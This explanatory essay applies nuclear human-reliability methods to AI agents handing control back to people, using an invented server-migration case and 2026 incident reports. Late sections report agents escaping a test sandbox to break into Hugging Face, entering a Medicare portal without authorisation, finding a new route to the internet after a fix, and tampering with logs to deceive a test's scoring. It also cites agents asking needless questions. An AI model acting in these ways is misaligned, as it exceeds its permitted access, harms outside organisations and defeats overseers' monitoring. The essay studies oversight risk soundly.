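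Accident records reinforce this bias. According to the National Research Council, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found that human error contributed substantially to more than 75 per cent of significant operating events in US nuclear plants between 1992 and 1997. But that sample includes only events that went wrong, so it cannot show how often someone noticed a problem and prevented an event. The 75 per cent figure is therefore not the probability that people will fail, and it is little evidence of whether a plant would be safer with less human involvement.

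Analysts could include improvisation in a risk model, but its effect can go either way. Suppose that crews fail at the prescribed action one time in ten and rescue 30 per cent of those failures by improvising. The failure probability falls from 0.1 to 0.07. But some crews that would have succeeded may depart from the instructions and make things worse, as the operators at Fukushima's Unit 3 did when they shut down a working injection pump. If this happens in 2 per cent of the other 90 cases in every 100, the total is

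0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.088.

At 4 per cent, the total is 0.106, which is worse than with no improvisation. Even uncommon harmful changes can cancel the benefit, because there are nine times as many successes to spoil as failures to rescue. An analyst therefore needs to know both how often improvisation rescues a failure and how often it spoils a success, and cannot estimate either rate from a collection of impressive recoveries.

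Risk analysts can also reply that decisions need comparable numbers. A regulator has to decide whether a diesel generator may stay out of service for another week, and an owner has to choose between a second pump and more frequent training. Saying that crews are resilient does not help much with either choice. To give a probability, analysts have to state what they assume about the crew, and others can then challenge those assumptions. This reply is persuasive for known actions, where analysts can check many of the assumptions. For improvised actions, a comparison can rest on little more than two guesses about whether someone will think of what to do.

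Resilience engineering does not yet offer a measure that could replace error probabilities in such decisions. Hancock and colleagues found a gap in how researchers assess resilience during unexpected airline events and considered a formal meta-analysis impossible. Resilience engineering's practical advice can still be useful without a number, such as keeping spare batteries, drawings and radios within reach and making clear who may approve a departure from the guidelines.

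Researchers have started to collect data on success as well as failure. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* describes simulated arrivals at Charlotte airport that recreate documented cases in which pilots coped well with a disturbance. Each scenario gives crews two opportunities to anticipate, monitor, respond or learn. If many crews fly the same scenario, researchers can see how often they recover and what the successful ones do differently. They can't infer how often crews rescue flights in general, because the scenarios come from cases that pilots had handled well.

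## Do these methods apply when an AI system hands control back to people?

Handback is the return of control from an automated or AI system to a person. The AI systems that matter most here are agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing software or managing servers. Someone who takes over from an agent may, much like a FLEX crew, face a deadline with little practice.

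A handback can begin as a planned request for help, when the agent cannot continue or is not permitted to, and asks a person to take over. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design proposal, recommends that the agent make this request before a frustrated user demands it, give the reason, and pass on a readable summary of everything it has tried. The request also gives an analyst a clear starting point for measuring time.

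In an abrupt failure, the agent crashes or loses access without warning. The person gets no summary, and the first sign may be that something else has stopped working.

In the third case, people notice a problem while the agent is still running and decide to take over, so they have to stop the agent as well as do its job. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its task, and points out that both depend on what happens to actions already in progress. The system might abandon a step halfway, finish it or try to undo it, and each leaves people with a different situation to handle.

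The word "handback" is not standard. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), the "handback rate" measures how often control returns to the agent after a person has stepped in, which is the reverse of an AI system handing control back to people.

Planned requests for human input should be the easiest kind to handle, but too many can wear out the people who answer them. In the laboratory tasks of *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), agents asked needless questions on 82 to 93 per cent of unambiguous requests, such as asking which draft to send when only one fitted the description. Suppose 5 requests in 100 are ambiguous, and an agent asks about all of those and 85 per cent of the rest. It then asks about 86 questions in total, 81 of them needless. An engineer who has learned that 94 per cent of an agent's questions need no thought may answer a serious one without thinking.

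### An engineer takes over a company's servers

Suppose that an agent runs the servers of an online shop. At two in the morning, while moving the order database to new machines, it finds that two copies of the data disagree. It stops and asks the engineer on call to take over. The old machine's disk will be full in an hour, and after that the shop will lose new orders. (The case and its figures are invented.)

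Under IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst has to define the failure before going through the method's five failure modes. For example, an engineer who closes the shop at 02:20 loses sales but no data. This counts as a success if the event is "engineer fails to protect the orders", but as a failure if it is "engineer fails to keep the shop running".

| Failure mode | What the engineer must do | What the analyst would lack |
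|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice the message and see that it is not a routine question | How often engineers miss or dismiss such messages |
| Understanding | Work out which copy is right and what the agent changed before it stopped | How often an agent's summary is wrong or incomplete |
| Decision-making | Choose between finishing the move, reversing it and closing the shop | How often engineers choose badly, and an agreed definition of a bad choice |
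| Execution | Run the right commands on the right machine | Error rates for work the engineer normally leaves to the agent |
| Interteam coordination | Warn the payments team, and make sure no other agent restarts the move | Error rates for coordination between people and agents |

In the last row, the analyst also has to decide whether to treat an agent as a team or as equipment. IDHEAS-ECA uses interteam coordination for separate teams of people. If a second agent misreads the engineer's instruction and restarts the move, the analyst could treat this as a team misunderstanding a message or as an equipment malfunction, but the method has no values for an agent treated as a team.

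An analyst could still get a number from the tables, but NRC staff derived the values from data available by July 2019, before agents of this kind existed. Using those values for the server case means assuming that an engineer who takes over a half-finished job makes errors about as often as the people in the older data.

The time calculation depends less on those tables. Suppose that the engineer needs 10 minutes to wake up and log in, 15 to understand the problem from a good summary, 5 to decide, and 20 to do the work and check it. That makes 50 minutes on average. If the total has a standard deviation of 15 minutes and follows a normal distribution, the chance of missing the 60-minute deadline is

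Pt = 1 − Φ(10 / 15) = 0.25.

Without a usable summary, understanding the problem might take 40 minutes, for a total of 75. The chance of finishing late is then

Pt = 1 − Φ(−15 / 15) = 0.84.

The engineer's skill is the same in both cases, so whether the action is feasible can depend on the handover record. Researchers have started to measure the effects of a poor record, but mostly in handovers between AI models. *Handoff Debt* (2026) covers 6,120 runs in which a coding agent took over an interrupted task from another agent, and *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) also compares models as receivers. Such tests may show which records are worth keeping, but they cannot provide the 15- or 40-minute figures for someone who was asleep when the message arrived.

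### What carries over

Several ideas from nuclear HRA seem useful when an AI agent hands control back to people. Most apply only by analogy, because nobody appears to have tested them in that setting.

| Idea from HRA | In the server case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Check feasibility before estimating a probability | Whether the engineer has the passwords, tools and time to work without the agent | Analogy |
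| Analyse the decision and the hands-on work separately | Choosing to reverse the move, then reversing it | Analogy; an experiment on checking an agent's work is relevant |
| Treat both times as uncertain | How long the engineer needs, and when the disk fills | Studied in automated driving; analogy for AI agents |
| Allow for how often people train | How long since the engineer last moved a database by hand | Analogy; a few users report fading skills |
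| Allow for reluctance to give up the normal system | Restarting the agent in the hope that it works this time | Analogy |

Feasibility assessment is the safest of these methods to borrow because it requires no error rates. If only the agent's account can change the database, the engineer who takes over will fail every time, and the company can find that out in an afternoon.

Researchers have studied takeover in cars for years. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. The time budget runs from the request until the automation disengages. Comparing the two is similar to comparing time required with time available in HRA, but an HRA analyst would measure the time required until the car was safe. In the server case, the engineer's first conscious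 input is logging in, and most of the work comes after that. Driving studies are a good model for an experiment, but their takeover times should therefore not be used in the calculation for the server case.

An experiment with a coding agent is closer to the engineer's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which the agent produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, sometimes after misreading evidence of the defect. This supports a separate analysis of detection and understanding, since someone who could easily repair a fault may never notice it.

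The finding matters because of how people supervise agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that developers set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it live and review its work afterwards. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, which would have let through every hidden defect in the experiment.

Reluctance to abandon the normal system is harder to apply to AI agents. A shift supervisor has strong reasons to wait before declaring an ELAP. Stopping an agent may lose only a few minutes of work, in which case engineers might do it too readily. If the agent is running hundreds of machines that nobody else can manage, the engineer's position is more like the supervisor's.

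### How long people took to respond in 2026

Dates for the human response are available for two incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Neither was a handback, because no agent asked anyone to take over. People had to discover what the agents had done and contain it.

The first took place during internal tests of the models' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the second, an agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

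| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI recognised the problem | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notified the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| From first access to notification | 9 days | 83 days |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents' activity in the same research environment. Staff investigated and linked the activity to a security test, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop. After a shared internal service failed, responders found on 5 July that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, made changes and resumed the tests on 7 July. Those leading the incident response did not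 yet realise how significant the communication between agents was.

Detection therefore worked on 27 June, at least in part. It is unclear from the published account whether the staff misunderstood the activity or understood it and judged that the test could safely continue. An analyst would need to know which, because better monitoring would help with the first problem and clearer rules for stopping a test would help with the second.

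The result also depends on which event the analyst measures time from. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to find the link to Hugging Face and stop the tests. But the attack had ended six days before the alert, so even an instant response would have been too late to prevent it. Containment took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of models involved had been shut down, and on 29 July they shut down one more version they had since found.

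In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before and between the technical tasks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August after a retrospective review. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

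OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had wanted more facts before it contacted anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email. In that case, the agency's detection time would have been unlimited. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

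By the time of the hearing, OpenAI was monitoring training runs in real time. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed it to alert New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. Monitoring probably helped, but OpenAI had also decided to notify organisations before it understood everything, and it was under close public scrutiny. One later case cannot show how much each factor contributed.

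These incidents also cannot provide an error probability, because they became known through a slow response or a serious breach. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by October, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how often staff stopped an agent in time.

### Where the comparison with a nuclear plant breaks down

A US plant has fixed equipment and written FLEX guidelines, so the NRC's panel could work from a list of about a dozen tasks. An agent with access to a company's systems can do almost anything its permissions allow, and it may hand back a task that nobody has defined in advance. Analysts have no comparable list of tasks for agents, so they have no error rates for those tasks.

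The closest measurements come from people who worked alongside an agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. The employees ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

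| Task | Failed attempts | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | 0.003 to 0.48 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| Compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets | 10 of 12 | 0.52 to 0.98 |

These are failures of the person and the agent together, not of a person who has taken over. Pooling them gives 16 failures in 31 attempts, or 0.52, which is far too high for the pizza task and too low for the ticket task. A single error probability for "supervising an agent" would likewise be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

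The study also gives analysts reason to be cautious about crediting better displays. A later experiment tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. An HRA analyst who lowered the error probability because of the new display would have overestimated its effect on accuracy, although the time saved might still matter in the server case.

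AI systems also change faster than analysts can study them. The NRC took about two years to publish its FLEX panel's full results, and a company may replace the model behind its agent several times in that period. Even similar systems can require very different amounts of human work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. An error rate measured with one agent may therefore be a poor guide to its replacement, even if the two score almost the same.

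The time available to act may be unknown or may already have run out. At a plant, engineers can calculate roughly how long the batteries will last. An AI agent could delete a database in seconds, before its message reaches anyone, or leave a fault that stays hidden for weeks. The server example generously assumes an hour before the disk fills.

The risk of losing skills also differs. FLEX crews rarely use the portable equipment, but they operate the rest of the plant every day. An engineer whose agent does all the routine work may lose ordinary skills through disuse. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", which describes how automation turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when it fails. They also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described their coding skills as "getting rusty", though this was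 a personal impression and not a measured decline.

Many agents may currently stop too often for people's skills to fade completely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. With longer runs, people would be interrupted less often but would also have less practice when they had to intervene.

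The person taking over may have to rely on what the agent reports about its own work. In the single failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two. A water gauge that read too high also misled operators at Fukushima. That gauge had a physical fault that engineers could later explain, but an agent may also write the summary of what went wrong. If it stopped because it had confused two databases, its summary may contain the same confusion. An analyst should then treat the agent's error and the engineer's misunderstanding as dependent.

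Records may also be false because an agent has tampered with them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that agents tried to tamper with logs to deceive the test's scoring system. These agents were not trying to deceive an engineer taking over, but people who inherit an agent's work need at least one source of information that the agent cannot alter.

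Above all, nuclear hazards do not respond to the operator's plans. A flood may block the road to the generator, but it will not look for another way in when the crew closes a gate. OpenAI's agents did something similar when, a day after the company had closed off one weakness and resumed testing on 7 July, agents gained internet access by a different route. OpenAI attributes their actions to attempts to solve the test, so the problem can arise without any hostility towards the people in charge.

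This undermines a basic step in a risk model, which multiplies the frequency of a hazard by the probability that people fail to deal with it. The calculation works if the hazard stays the same whatever people do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts to get past it. For a single attempt the failure probability is 0.001. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents in the July incident, and if each made one independent attempt, the probability of at least one success would be

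1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 0.70.

Agents that share what they have learned could do better than this, because their attempts are not independent. A probability of 0.001 from ordinary testing would then be a poor guide to how long the safeguard would last.

### Risk assessment for AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes a framework, adapted from nuclear methods, for assessing general-purpose AI systems. Assessors look for hazards by working through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity, record the evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

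Wisakanto and colleagues expect the nuclear method to need changes. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power supply from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. Its decision rules are opaque and may change with each release. The system may also fail in ways that the assessors did not list. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

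For the server case, bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.036, but they widen when an analyst combines them. If an agent hands back a dangerous job between 1 and 10 times a year, and the engineer fails between one time in 100 and one time in 10, the expected number of failures is between 0.01 and 1 a year. A company that could tolerate one failure in 20 years could not tell from that range whether its failure rate was acceptable.

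*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats the person and the AI system as two layers of protection. It gives the example of a researcher who spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss a hazard with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. But people who rely on the assistant may stop looking where it reports nothing. If the researcher misses 60 per cent of the hazards that the assistant misses, the probability that both miss a hazard rises to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, hardly better than 0.2 for the researcher alone. The paper's projected gains assume weakly related errors, and the coding experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption. After a handback there may be no second layer, because the agent has stopped and the engineer is working alone.

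Nobody seems to have published a validated probability that a person will fail to take over from an AI agent. Studies of agents measure how well people check the agents' work, how well people and agents perform together, or how well one model continues another's work. To estimate this probability, researchers would have to interrupt agents at fixed points in realistic jobs, hand the work to people who had not been watching, and count how many reached a defined safe state before a deadline. The result would apply only to the agents, people and jobs tested, just as the FLEX panel's estimates apply only to its two scenarios.
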